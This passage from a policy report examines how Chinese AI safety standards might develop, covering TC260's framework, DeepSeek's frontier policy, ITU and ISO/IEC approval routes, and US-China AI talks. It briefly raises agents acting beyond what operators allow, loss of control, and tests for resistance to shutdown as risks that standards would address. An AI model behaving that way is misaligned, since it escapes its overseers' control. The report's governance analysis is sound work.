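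Most of TC260's work on agents addresses more ordinary problems. Concordia found that the 90-page report dealt mainly with near-term risks such as data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that cascade from one system to another. The report also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia reads as a sign of some concern about losing control.

Version 3.0 of TC260's framework has an annex on managing the risks of agents, which is nine pages long in the Chinese text, three times the length of the annex on grading. In the main text, TC260 groups agent risks into the misuse of identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memories. These headings suit a cybersecurity committee, and engineers can turn them into controls fairly easily. But an agent with correct permissions and clean memory could still use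 both to do something its operator would not have allowed.

TC260 had been discussing agent standards for at least five months by the time version 3.0 of the framework came out. The framework and the standards therefore developed together on agents, and the framework may have included ideas that working groups had already agreed on. Carnegie's suggestion that version 2.0 previewed the standards does not fully apply to version 3.0. Frontier risks that appear only in the framework, such as recursive self-improvement, may be further from becoming standards than their prominence in the preface suggests.

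The mandatory standard on companion chatbots gives some idea of how long a standard takes. The CAC published draft rules for these services in December 2025 and final rules in April 2026, which took effect in July. WG9's leaders expect the matching standard to be approved in April 2027, a year after the final rules were published. A standard for agents could take longer, since participants in Zhuhai still disagreed about what counts as an agent.

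### What TC260 would need before it could codify a developer's framework

A standard based on DeepSeek's policy would need capability thresholds that two testers could apply with the same result. TC260's risk levels don't provide these because they grade how AI is used, and DeepSeek's own tiers don't because they change as rival models do. A standard that copied DeepSeek's tiers would need an official list of reference models and agreed tests for ranking them. Its maintainers would have to update the list with every major release, or it would be out of date within months.

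Fixed thresholds would be easier to enforce. For example, TC260 could require extra safeguards for any model that completes a set share of agreed hacking tasks, whatever rival models can do. The Shanghai framework offers red and yellow lines as a starting point, but its method relies on judging how well society could withstand the harm. TC260 would have to replace at least part of that judgement with tests and revise them as models improved.

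TC260 would also have to add duties that apply before release. The CAC's filing process is a natural point to check public services in China. A frontier standard could require dangerous-capability tests with the filters off, prohibit release above a certain level of risk, and require a report to the CAC. It would not cover models that a company uses only internally, which the interim measures exempt.

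An ethics regulation issued by the industry ministry and nine other institutions on 2 April 2026 could cover some of that gap. It requires companies to set up AI ethics committees to review projects, and some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. Because the committees review projects before work starts, they could in principle review a dangerous model that nobody plans to release.

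DeepSeek's "AI science and technology ethics committee" has nearly the same name as these reviews, so DeepSeek may have set it up partly to comply. CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute plan to develop supporting standards on how such committees assess risk and conduct reviews. Those standards could make part of DeepSeek's approval procedure common practice without any action by TC260. But a committee can follow every procedural rule and still approve a dangerous model if no standard sets a limit on acceptable risk.

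Open weights are the hardest part. In version 3.0, TC260 correctly identifies the two main problems: users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy. It also notes that closed models have opaque safety rules that are hard for outsiders to check. However, it doesn't require developers to test for these weaknesses before publishing a model.

Wen's interviewer said that version 3.0 also sets out prohibited acts and "red lines" for downloading and using open-source models, according to the fuller transcript in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). These red lines apply to users, whereas DeepSeek's apply to the developer. A ban on misuse may deter a Chinese company that depends on the CAC's goodwill, but it is unlikely to deter a criminal abroad.

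Any such standard would also need people who can run the tests. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies behind version 3.0, describes a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's support centre says regular professional testing is still lacking for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. Both are quoted in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). If testers can't yet check guardrails routinely, they are probably not ready to fine-tune a frontier model and measure how much it helps with a cyberattack.

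A developer's framework could become a national standard in stages. In the same report, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance suggests that industry bodies bring users and security companies together to write group standards, some of which could become sector or national standards. DeepSeek's rule about testing without the service's filters would be a good candidate because it is specific and an auditor could check it. DeepSeek also requires a "sufficient" safety margin, but someone would have to define "sufficient" before that requirement would make a good standard.

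The CAC could also move faster, as it did with generative AI in 2024. TC260 could publish a short technical document on dangerous-capability tests, and the CAC could ask for the results when companies file new services. DeepSeek would then have to run the tests on any model it wanted to offer through its Chinese chatbot, perhaps a year or more before a national standard existed. The CAC would probably need a new rule to cover a model that DeepSeek published only as weights.

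## How a Chinese text could become an ITU or ISO/IEC standard

A Chinese text on frontier risk could become an international standard by two routes. The industry ministry represents China at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, so a CAICT test method would most naturally go there. The national standards administration represents China at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which have a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42. A TC260 standard would go to ISO and IEC, perhaps through their security subcommittee, SC 27, which is TC260's usual counterpart.

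TC260 set up a study group in spring 2026. According to SESEC, the group compares Chinese and international cybersecurity standards and helps prepare China's proposals. Lin Ning of the China Electronics Standardization Institute chairs the group.

### How a proposal enters the ITU

The ITU's standards arm, ITU-T, calls its voluntary standards Recommendations. Its members are governments (Member States), companies and other organisations (Sector Members), smaller participants (Associates), and universities.

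Suppose CAICT wanted an international test of how much a model helps with cyberattacks once its filters are off.

1. The Chinese delegation, or a member company such as Huawei, sends a proposal to a study group. ITU-T's *New normative work item A.1 justification template* (2019) asks for the scope, a summary, related standards, the approval procedure and the members that will help with the work.
2. The study group decides by consensus at a meeting whether to start the project, which ITU-T calls a work item.
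3. Experts draft the text under a rapporteur, who runs one of the group's standing topics.
4. The study group sends the finished draft for approval.

Members have argued for years about how much support a proposal should need. In 2016 the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT) opposed a rule requiring four supporters from four countries because it could discourage members from taking part. A later contribution to ITU-T defended the wording "at least two ITU-T members", which sets no condition about countries. Under that wording, two Chinese companies could supply all the required support, although other members could still withhold consensus. ITU-T's *Draft revised Recommendation ITU‑T A.1* reopened the working methods in January 2026, so the required number of supporters may change.

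Three study groups matter most for AI. Study Group 17 covers security, Study Group 13 covers future networks and trust in them, and Study Group 21 covers multimedia, which in practice includes foundation models and AI agents. Study Group 21 inherited its AI work from Study Group 16, which Luo Zhong of Huawei chaired until 2024. Zhao Houlin of China led the ITU from 2015 to 2022. Such posts help a country shape agendas and find compromises, but a chair can't approve a text alone.

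### Fast and slow approval at the ITU

ITU-T approves most technical texts through the alternative approval process (AAP), set out in Recommendation A.8 (ITU-T, 2024). The study group consents to the draft, and a four-week "last call" for comments follows. If nobody raises a substantive problem, ITU-T approves the text. Otherwise the editors revise it, and it goes either to a further three-week review or back to a study group meeting. Two Member States can block the text at that meeting by objecting, whereas a company can comment but not block it.

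The traditional approval process (TAP) is for texts with policy or regulatory implications. The study group determines that a draft is ready, and ITU-T then consults governments for about three months. At least 70% of those that reply must agree to let the group decide. A single Member State can then block the text by objecting at the meeting.

AAP is much faster than TAP. ISO (2026) circulates monthly lists of work at the three organisations. All the Recommendations that ITU-T approved in August 2026 used AAP, and most had been due for consent only in July. The July list has five TAP approvals, all of which had been due for determination in October 2025, so the last part of the process took about nine months.

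The five texts also suggest that governments use TAP even for subjects that aren't obviously political. One text covers robots that inspect transport tunnels, and another covers the analysis of sounds from electrical equipment. If those went through TAP, a text on when a company must withhold a model almost certainly would too.

A sponsor could try to avoid TAP by presenting a frontier test as a purely technical method with no pass mark. But APT (2020) argued that governments should be able to reconsider the approval procedure when changes to a draft have policy or regulatory implications. A sponsor that added a release threshold late could lose the fast route.

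### How a proposal passes ISO/IEC SC 42

Each country has one vote in SC 42, cast by its national body. DeepSeek couldn't submit its policy directly, but it could work through the Chinese committee that mirrors SC 42. American companies do the same in their own country. INCITS's *AI* lists people from Google and Microsoft among the officers of the US committee that feeds into SC 42. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) also provides SC 42's secretariat, according to its *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026).

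A project passes through these stages under the ISO/IEC Directives:

1. **Proposal.** A national body or SC 42 itself proposes a project. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it, and at least five of those in favour must name experts to work on it.
2. **Preparation.** A working group writes a draft. Its experts contribute as individuals and try to reach consensus.
3. **Committee draft.** National bodies comment or vote, and the working group revises the text until there is enough agreement.
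4. **Enquiry.** For a full International Standard, two-thirds of the participating members that vote must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. A final ballot follows if the text changes technically.
5. **Publication.**

A Technical Specification, a less mature kind of document, skips the enquiry ballot and needs only a two-thirds majority of the participating members that vote. If 30 participating members voted on a frontier-risk text, with 22 in favour and eight against, it would pass as a Technical Specification with 73% support. The same vote would fail to approve it as an International Standard, because the 27% against would exceed the 25% limit.

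SC 42 defines consensus as the absence of sustained opposition, so one country's objection usually can't block a text. In October 2024, for instance, the committee extended the deadline for a standard on classifying AI methods despite an objection from the United Kingdom (ISO/IEC, 2024).

Starting a project is harder at ISO/IEC than at the ITU. The ballot on ISO/IEC's *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* (2025) closed on 9 December 2025. By late January, ISO/IEC (2026) had listed the framework as preliminary work, the stage before a formal proposal. The listing gives no reason for the step back, but the usual reasons are too few votes or too few experts. The proposal covered testing, bias, risk management and deployment in several industries, which may have been too much for one standard.

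### Which route suits a text on frontier risk

A Chinese sponsor would probably find it easier to start a frontier-risk project at the ITU, but easier to get a contested one approved at ISO/IEC. Two supporters may be enough to bring a proposal to an ITU study group, while ISO/IEC's SC 42 requires a two-thirds majority and experts from five countries to start a project. But the United States alone could block final approval of an ITU text under the Traditional Approval Process (TAP), whereas it would need allies to block one in SC 42.

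The best route therefore depends on the text. A narrow method for running cyber tests on an open-weight model could pass through the ITU quickly if no government saw it as policy. A standard on when developers should withhold a model would have a better chance at ISO/IEC, if its Chinese sponsors found enough support beyond their usual partners. The sponsors could also start with a Technical Specification and try for a full standard later.

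ITU and ISO/IEC can also publish a common text, and an ITU-T resolution covers keeping such work aligned (ITU-T, 2024). One precedent is X.509, the standard for the digital certificates that secure websites, which is both an ITU Recommendation and an ISO/IEC standard. A common text would give a frontier safety standard the widest reach, but it would have to satisfy both sets of rules.

An ITU text alone would probably influence Western developers less than an ISO/IEC standard. These developers' staff help set national positions for SC 42, and buyers already ask for certification to ISO/IEC standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management. European standards bodies can adopt ISO/IEC texts and adapt them to EU law, while ITU Recommendations have fewer such links to the rules that OpenAI or Anthropic must follow. An ITU Recommendation would matter more to a government that is choosing a supplier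 of AI services and lacks the staff to write its own standards.

### What Chinese companies gained from surveillance standards

Chinese companies have already proposed ITU standards for a controversial technology. In December 2019, the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among those proposing standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Critics worried that equipment makers were putting policy choices into technical documents with little scrutiny from human rights specialists. They also expected countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia to adopt the standards.

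The ITU has since issued several Recommendations on video surveillance. In August 2026 it approved another, on assembling digital models for surveillance systems. A vendor whose product matches one of these Recommendations can say in contract bids that the product meets an international standard. A rival may have to redesign its own product to make the same claim.

Sponsoring standards didn't open markets where governments were reluctant. The US government had put Dahua on its export blacklist two months before the 2019 report, and no ITU text changed that. The EU later restricted police use of live facial recognition in public places through the AI Act. A frontier-risk Recommendation could similarly spread through procurement in some countries while American and European regulators ignored it.

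Chinese AI developers may be less eager than surveillance companies to supply the experts. A surveillance company sells more cameras if buyers adopt its specification, but an AI developer gains much less from a standard that could delay its own models.

### International projects closest to frontier risk

None of the ITU or SC 42 projects in the table is a standard on frontier risk. The July and August 2026 lists cover 149 ITU-T texts, and no title refers to dangerous capabilities, biological weapons or loss of control. The lists include only texts that ITU-T had approved or agreed, so a draft on these subjects could still be in preparation.

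| Project | Who proposed or leads it | Scope | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | SC 42 formally; Alibaba's Qing An named as project leader | Risks of generative AI systems | Committee draft since 8 May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Singapore | Benchmarks and red-teaming for generative AI | Under discussion at SC 42 in April 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 26200 | Not named in the listing | Evaluation and responsible use of open, general-purpose language models | Preliminary work since January 2026 |
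| ISO 26983 | Not named; ISO's blockchain committee is responsible | Managing the trustworthiness of agents | Proposal ballot from August 2026 |
| ITU-T F.748.85 | Not named; Study Group 21 | Assessment criteria for vision foundation models | Approved August 2026 |
| ITU-T F.748.93 | Not named; Study Group 21 | How AI agents work with one another | Approved August 2026 |
| ITU-T Y.3262 | Not named; Study Group 13 | Trust in networks and services that use AI | Approved August 2026 |

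Singapore's project may matter most for testing. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that SC 42 considered the project at a meeting with more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, including some from China and the United States. According to w.media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026), the project builds on Singapore's existing AI testing toolkits, including one for language-model applications. These toolkits don't test for weapons or resistance to shutdown, but an agreed way to report red-teaming exercises would make it easier to compare tests for those risks too.

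The ITU's agent texts are further from frontier safety. Interoperability standards help one company's agent communicate with another's, which is commercially useful but could also spread a failure faster. A developer can't use them to determine whether an agent will stop when ordered to.

The only standards project focused on frontier risk is a US national one, INCITS 594202x. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced it in June. It will cover the whole process of managing risks from the most advanced general-purpose models, including cyber and biological threats. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, has endorsed the work.

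INCITS also runs the American committee for SC 42, so the United States could later propose the result as an international standard. If a Chinese sponsor waited for TC260 to finish a national standard, SC 42 might already be considering an American draft. The sponsor could still influence that draft by sending experts and comments, but the basic definitions and structure would be harder to change.

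### The generative AI guide that Alibaba is helping to write

TS 25568, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, is the strongest evidence of Chinese influence on an international AI risk text. According to Xinhuanet, Chinese officials announced a guide with the same title in November 2026 and called it the world's first proposed international standard on generative AI governance. They said it addressed deepfakes and model poisoning.

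The proposal is much broader than that. ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024) lists nine new or worsened risks. One is that easy access to knowledge could help malicious users without specialist training, for example with malware or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The others include hallucination, leaks of sensitive information, copyright infringement and attacks through prompts.

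Weapons appear only in the justification for the project, while the scope refers generally to risk sources, stakeholders, analysis and controls. National experts could use that general wording to add dangerous-capability tests, or they could produce a guide that mainly helps companies deal with false and harmful content. Loss of control is not among the nine risks, and the closest one is that people who rely too much on AI might be manipulated.

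The proposal also argues that it is inefficient to make people manage risks at stages where they have no means of control, which matters for open weights. A developer could use this to argue that those who modify a downloaded model should be responsible for the result. Someone else could reply that only the developer can test the weights before publication, so it should do more at that stage. Alibaba publishes open-weight models and has an obvious interest in the answer, but its employee can't settle the matter without the other experts.

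SC 42's twelve-week proposal ballot closed on 22 January 2025. The plan's last target date, presumably for publication, is 20 January 2027. ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2026) shows that the committee-draft stage began only on 8 May 2026. The experts still had to deal with comments and hold another ballot, so they will probably miss the target.

### What the figure of 78 standards counts

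China "has spearheaded the development of 78 international standards" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The State Administration for Market Regulation, the agency that oversees China's standards administration, gave the figure at a press conference on 24 November. The 78 standards are made up of 29 foundational standards and 49 for particular industries, such as smart cities and manufacturing.

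央广网's fuller account of the press conference shows that the total of 78 includes unfinished standards. One example, on AI models for running smart cities, had just been approved as a project, with experts from 16 countries taking part. Another is a series on predicting when industrial machines will fail, and only its first part had appeared.

The agency doesn't define "lead". At ISO/IEC, the word could mean that China made the proposal, that a Chinese expert is the project leader, or that a Chinese organisation runs the responsible committee. In the case of the Alibaba-led guide, China can fairly claim to lead through Qing An, but SC 42 is the formal proposer and the contact person works at the American standards institute. A project leader organises the drafting and can shape the first version considerably, but national bodies can still change it or vote it down.

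Nobody has published how many of the standards concern safety. The 29 foundational standards cover data governance, human-computer interaction, and *anquan* and trustworthiness, among other areas. Most of the safety work is presumably in that group, but there is no basis for counting all 29 as safety standards. The officials linked only one project, the guide on generative AI, to governing model risks, and it is not specifically about frontier risk. The figure also probably leaves out work at the ITU, where the industry ministry is in charge of China's participation.

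China is still putting a large effort into international AI standards. Shenzhen Daily's *China to set 50 new standards* (2024) reported an official target of taking part in more than 20 of them by 2026. China has also registered nearly 400 experts in ISO/IEC's AI work. SC 42 itself accounts for 155 registrations, though some people may be counted more than once because they belong to several groups. These registrations cover every SC 42 working group, so China has an expert in place whenever a draft touches on frontier risk. That may prove more useful than the number of projects it leads.

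### What risk management standards already cover

A frontier standard could build on existing safety frameworks and risk standards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, the Oxford-led study, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with general risk standards, including ISO 31000, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, and rules for medical devices. The frameworks and standards follow fairly similar processes overall, but each has useful parts that the other lacks.

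| Part of the process | What existing standards offer | What frontier frameworks add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility | Accountable top managers, separate oversight and enough resources | Channels for reporting serious incidents; outside testing |
| Deciding what is acceptable | Criteria that combine severity and likelihood | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
| Finding risks | A systematic search, including gaps in knowledge | A ready list of catastrophic risks |
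| Analysing risks | Several methods, with checks on existing safeguards | Early signs that trigger deeper tests; tests with extra tools |
| Reducing risks | A justified plan and a check on the remaining risk | Misuse filters and staged release |

Thresholds are the hardest part to reconcile. In aviation, the acceptable rate of catastrophic failure is below one per billion flight hours. A frontier framework usually describes a capability, such as helping a novice make a weapon, but not how likely an attack would then become. Two developers can therefore use "high" for different amounts of risk.

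DeepSeek's policy may be slightly closer to the ISO approach because, according to press accounts, the company estimates both likelihood and severity. Its tiers are further from that approach because they depend on rival models.

Medical device rules suggest a more careful way to use such comparisons. A manufacturer may rely on a risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically checking how the differences between the devices could affect the hazards. A similar rule would require DeepSeek to check that its model and the reference model are real substitutes, which a benchmark score alone can't show.

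General standards also tend to start from the intended use, as TC260's risk grades do, so a frontier standard would need separate rules for the model itself. It would also need updates more often than every five years, ISO's normal review interval. The standard could define the stable process and leave the tests and thresholds to an annex or a separate document that experts can revise more often.

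### What US export rules allow

The US government put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019 and added Zhipu in January 2025. American companies generally need a licence to give a listed firm goods, software or technology that US export rules cover. After Huawei was listed, some American engineers were unsure whether they could discuss a draft standard with the company's staff.

The Commerce Department exempted standards work with Huawei in June 2020 and extended the exemption to other companies on its Entity List in September 2022, so Zhipu's later listing need not keep it out of that work. Under the rules, which the department revised again in July 2024, American companies can share some encryption technology, and technology subject only to the lightest export controls, when the purpose is to develop a standard. Published information is generally outside the controls. A listing also does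 not take away China's vote or prevent a listed company's expert from joining a Chinese delegation.

This should be enough for work on definitions, risk committees, model cards or the steps of an evaluation. Dangerous-capability tests could be more difficult, because a realistic biological test might contain unpublished technical knowledge that the US controls more strictly and that the standards exemption wouldn't cover. The drafters could avoid the problem by standardising how to run and report the test while each country's evaluators keep their own questions secret. Results from different countries would then be harder to compare, unless the evaluators agreed on a way to show that their questions were equally difficult.

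## Whether Chinese and Western practice will converge or compete

Engineers at DeepSeek and Anthropic could worry about the same cyberattack and test for it with the same benchmark, yet follow different rules on when to withhold a model. European regulators might then refuse to rely on DeepSeek's test report, even if the test was good. Chinese and Western practice could therefore converge on some of the points below but not others.

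| What could converge | Evidence that would count | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risks named | Governments and developers on both sides list the same severe risks and keep them when they revise their texts | Mostly converged on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control |
| The tests used | Evaluators in both countries run the same tests under the same conditions and get similar results for the same model | Some shared benchmarks among researchers; the tests that the CAC requires mainly concern content |
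| The thresholds that trigger action | The same test result leads developers in both countries to take similar measures | Little sign of it; DeepSeek's tiers depend on rival models, while OpenAI and Anthropic have some fixed baselines |
| Recognition of results | A regulator accepts a test report from the other side without repeating the work | No reported example |

Agreement gets harder further down the table. A government can easily add loss of control to a list of risks, but a regulator that accepts a foreign test report has to trust people it can't inspect or punish. Matching risk lists are therefore weak evidence that agreement on the other rows will follow. The AIIA commitments, for instance, share much of the Seoul wording but have no thresholds.

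The lists moved closer together during 2026. After the World AI Conference in July, Graylin and colleagues judged that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to interest Chinese officials, and that cooperation against criminals seeking cyber, biological or chemical weapons had better prospects. By 10 September, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China (2026), had reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks. On 15 September, a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called for safeguards to stop AI "from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). These statements don't show that any Chinese developer has changed its tests, but Graylin and colleagues' judgement may already be too pessimistic.

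### What the American and Chinese governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in 2024 and achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Direct talks on AI safety then stopped for two years. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to restart the talks.

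| Date in 2026 | Meeting | Result on AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13–15 May | Trump's visit to China | Agreement to start a government dialogue |
| 20 September | Economic officials in New York | First talks; an American proposal for reporting incidents |
| 23–25 September | Xi's visit to Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Support for undefined "minimum guardrails"; agreement to keep humans involved in major military decisions |

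The New York talks lasted about eight hours and covered trade as well as AI. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reports that the American side, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The Chinese readout, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has only one sentence on AI and gives no details.

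It is unclear whether standards were on the agenda for the talks. *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Bessent said beforehand he was open to discussing how to avoid shared risks and a "bifurcation of our two systems". He also expected to discuss both open and closed models. Avoiding bifurcation could include agreeing on technical standards, but he didn't explain the phrase. Neither side mentioned standards or common tests in their reported remarks after the meeting.

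The agreement that followed Xi's visit to Washington is similarly thin. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. Both governments promise a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, another round in November and a channel for incidents. The main difference is that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. In the quoted passages, neither government commits to a test, a threshold or a standard.

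The incident channel could still lead to a small standard, because officials will need to agree on what counts as an incident. Suppose an agent running on a Chinese open-weight model breaks into an American hospital's network. The two governments would have to decide whether the channel covers open models that a foreign user has modified, how bad the damage must be, and what a notification should contain. Their answers would be shared definitions that evaluators could later reuse.

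The leaders went no further on civilian AI at Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent described a military agreement in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is more definite, but it doesn't affect how companies test or release models. It is unclear whether officials held the November round of the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

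Economic officials have led the talks so far. China's commerce ministry said that the New York session took place under the trade consultation mechanism and that follow-up work would continue under it, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). These officials can offer concessions such as lower tariffs or access to chips. But they don't write AI tests, and a quarrel over rare earths could stop their work on safety. An agreement on testing would need the CAC and, on the American side, technical staff from a body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

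The September agreements covered military communications and trade as well as AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites analysts who valued them mainly for creating working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. That seems fair. The talks have made it easier to converge on tests and thresholds, but they are not yet evidence that anyone is doing so.

### How far evaluators have converged

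The work of evaluators offers better evidence of convergence. When Concordia AI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, it also tested OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, so readers could compare a Chinese and an American model. One of its benchmarks, Agentic-Misalignment, has the same name as a test that Anthropic researchers published in 2025. An evaluator in Beijing can therefore use methods that American researchers already know, and those researchers can question how it applied them.

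The European AI Office chose Concordia AI for its 2026 workshop on outside evaluators, which is relevant to recognition, the hardest kind of convergence. If the Office adopts criteria that a Chinese organisation can meet, a developer might eventually be able to submit a Concordia report to show that it complies with the AI Act.

So far the Office has only asked for Concordia's views. It would be much stronger evidence if the Office accepted a report from Concordia, especially one that cleared a Chinese model for sale in Europe. Concordia would also have to satisfy the Office that its paid work for developers doesn't compromise its judgement. The workshop was European, so it shows nothing about whether American officials would trust a Chinese evaluator.

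Several people Graylin met in Shanghai suggested, without his asking, an international standard for safety evaluations modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In a session on cooperation, speakers argued that countries don't need identical laws if they can agree on vocabularies, protocols and test suites, and recognise one another's results. They cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies followed common procedures to avoid collisions while remaining enemies.

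The naval precedent suits the incident channel better than model testing, because captains can see whether another ship has changed course, while a foreign regulator can't see whether a laboratory left out its worst result. An agreement on tests would need a way to verify the results, such as letting foreign evaluators repeat a sample of the tests on the same model. This would be easier with open-weight models, since anyone can download them.

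Graylin doesn't name the people he spoke to, and they risk little by supporting an inspection agency that doesn't exist. They also doubted that the United States would keep its side of an agreement. Their most frequent request was for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists, so their interest in common tests may depend partly on what they get in return.

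### Who can speak for China on testing

Foreign governments that want to discuss testing with China might start with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its founders launched it in February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris summit and presented it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name, which translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", describes it more accurately.

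Singer, Elmgren and Guest (*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, 2025) used dozens of interviews and Chinese documents to study CnAISDA. They found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions and that it did not test models itself. CnAISDA brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

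The network's influential backers include Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, also appears to be closely connected to it. Singer and colleagues consider the network's claim to government support credible but could not establish its exact relationship with the state. They suggest a network suited Beijing because the government didn't have to choose one institution over the others.

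CnAISDA can therefore explain Chinese views on testing, but there is no sign that it can commit the government or any developer to anything. Several of its members test models, including for dangerous chemical knowledge, though Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work hard to judge. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, considers Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China. But the laboratory also builds models that compete with those it might assess, and he found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to a company's model before release.

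A foreign institute would need to deal with several Chinese bodies to reach a full agreement. It could discuss principles with CnAISDA, compare methods with Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT, and ask the CAC to give the results legal effect. Graylin says the United States, for its part, lacks both a structure for carrying out a technical agreement with China and a political coalition to support one.

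CnAISDA's clearest product since its launch is the revised set of safety commitments from July 2025. The organisation doesn't seem to have published a test of a frontier model under its own name. Triolo argues that outsiders should stop looking for one central Chinese institute, because specialised organisations now do different parts of the job. That is a reasonable defence of the network, but dividing the work this way also means that no single body can vouch for a Chinese test result to a foreign regulator.

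### Competing venues for AI rules

Beijing and Washington both rejected American technology leaders' September 2026 call to slow AI development. On 14 September, Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder sound governance (Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). The next day he said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. He also said that China took AI's risks seriously, and cited version 3.0 of TC260's framework as part of its response.

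According to Curi and Caputo, the Trump administration rejected the idea because of the race with China. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Neither government wants to slow down, so Beijing's answer to the companies is weak evidence of rivalry between them.

China and the United States disagree more clearly about who should write international rules. Guo said that China supports the UN as the main channel for global AI governance. Curi and Caputo report that American officials and the heads of leading AI companies discussed a US-led effort to coordinate global AI standards at the G7 in June. Each government thus prefers a venue where it has more influence, since China is not a G7 member but can count on support from many developing countries at the UN. According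 to the summary of Lim's article, Beijing wants an equal role in setting standards, which a G7 process wouldn't give it.

China has also created its own venue, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based. Reported members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, but no major Western democracy. Xi announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, along with cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

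WAICO invokes the UN Charter but is independent of the UN, which fits awkwardly with China's support for the UN as the main channel for AI governance. The UN had held its first global dialogue on the subject in Geneva only ten days before the signing. Critics can therefore see WAICO as a way to establish Chinese standards among its members before the UN agrees on anything. Defenders can reply that many developing countries want training and access to computing power, and that the UN is planning a fund for similar purposes.

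Graylin thinks the critics are right about China's intentions and the defenders are right about what WAICO does. The evidence is better for his judgement about what WAICO does, because its announced programmes are public while China's intentions have to be inferred. WAICO has not announced a standard for frontier testing. If it did, the standard would have no automatic standing at the ITU or ISO, but many of the governments in WAICO could support a Chinese proposal there. They could also require the standard when they buy AI services, which would give developers a reason to follow it.

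Rivalry over chips continues alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire predicts that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. He recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Chinese state media, according to Kimmel in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, accuse Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

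McGuire's approach could produce a limited agreement if Beijing cares enough about the chips, but it would also support the Chinese complaint. Directly exchanging chips for safety promises is also risky for the United States, because it can't easily take back chips it has sold, and a developer can weaken its testing without anyone outside noticing. The two sides could avoid this problem by starting with technical work that doesn't depend on concessions, and American export rules leave some room for that.

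### Whether warnings about open weights serve competition

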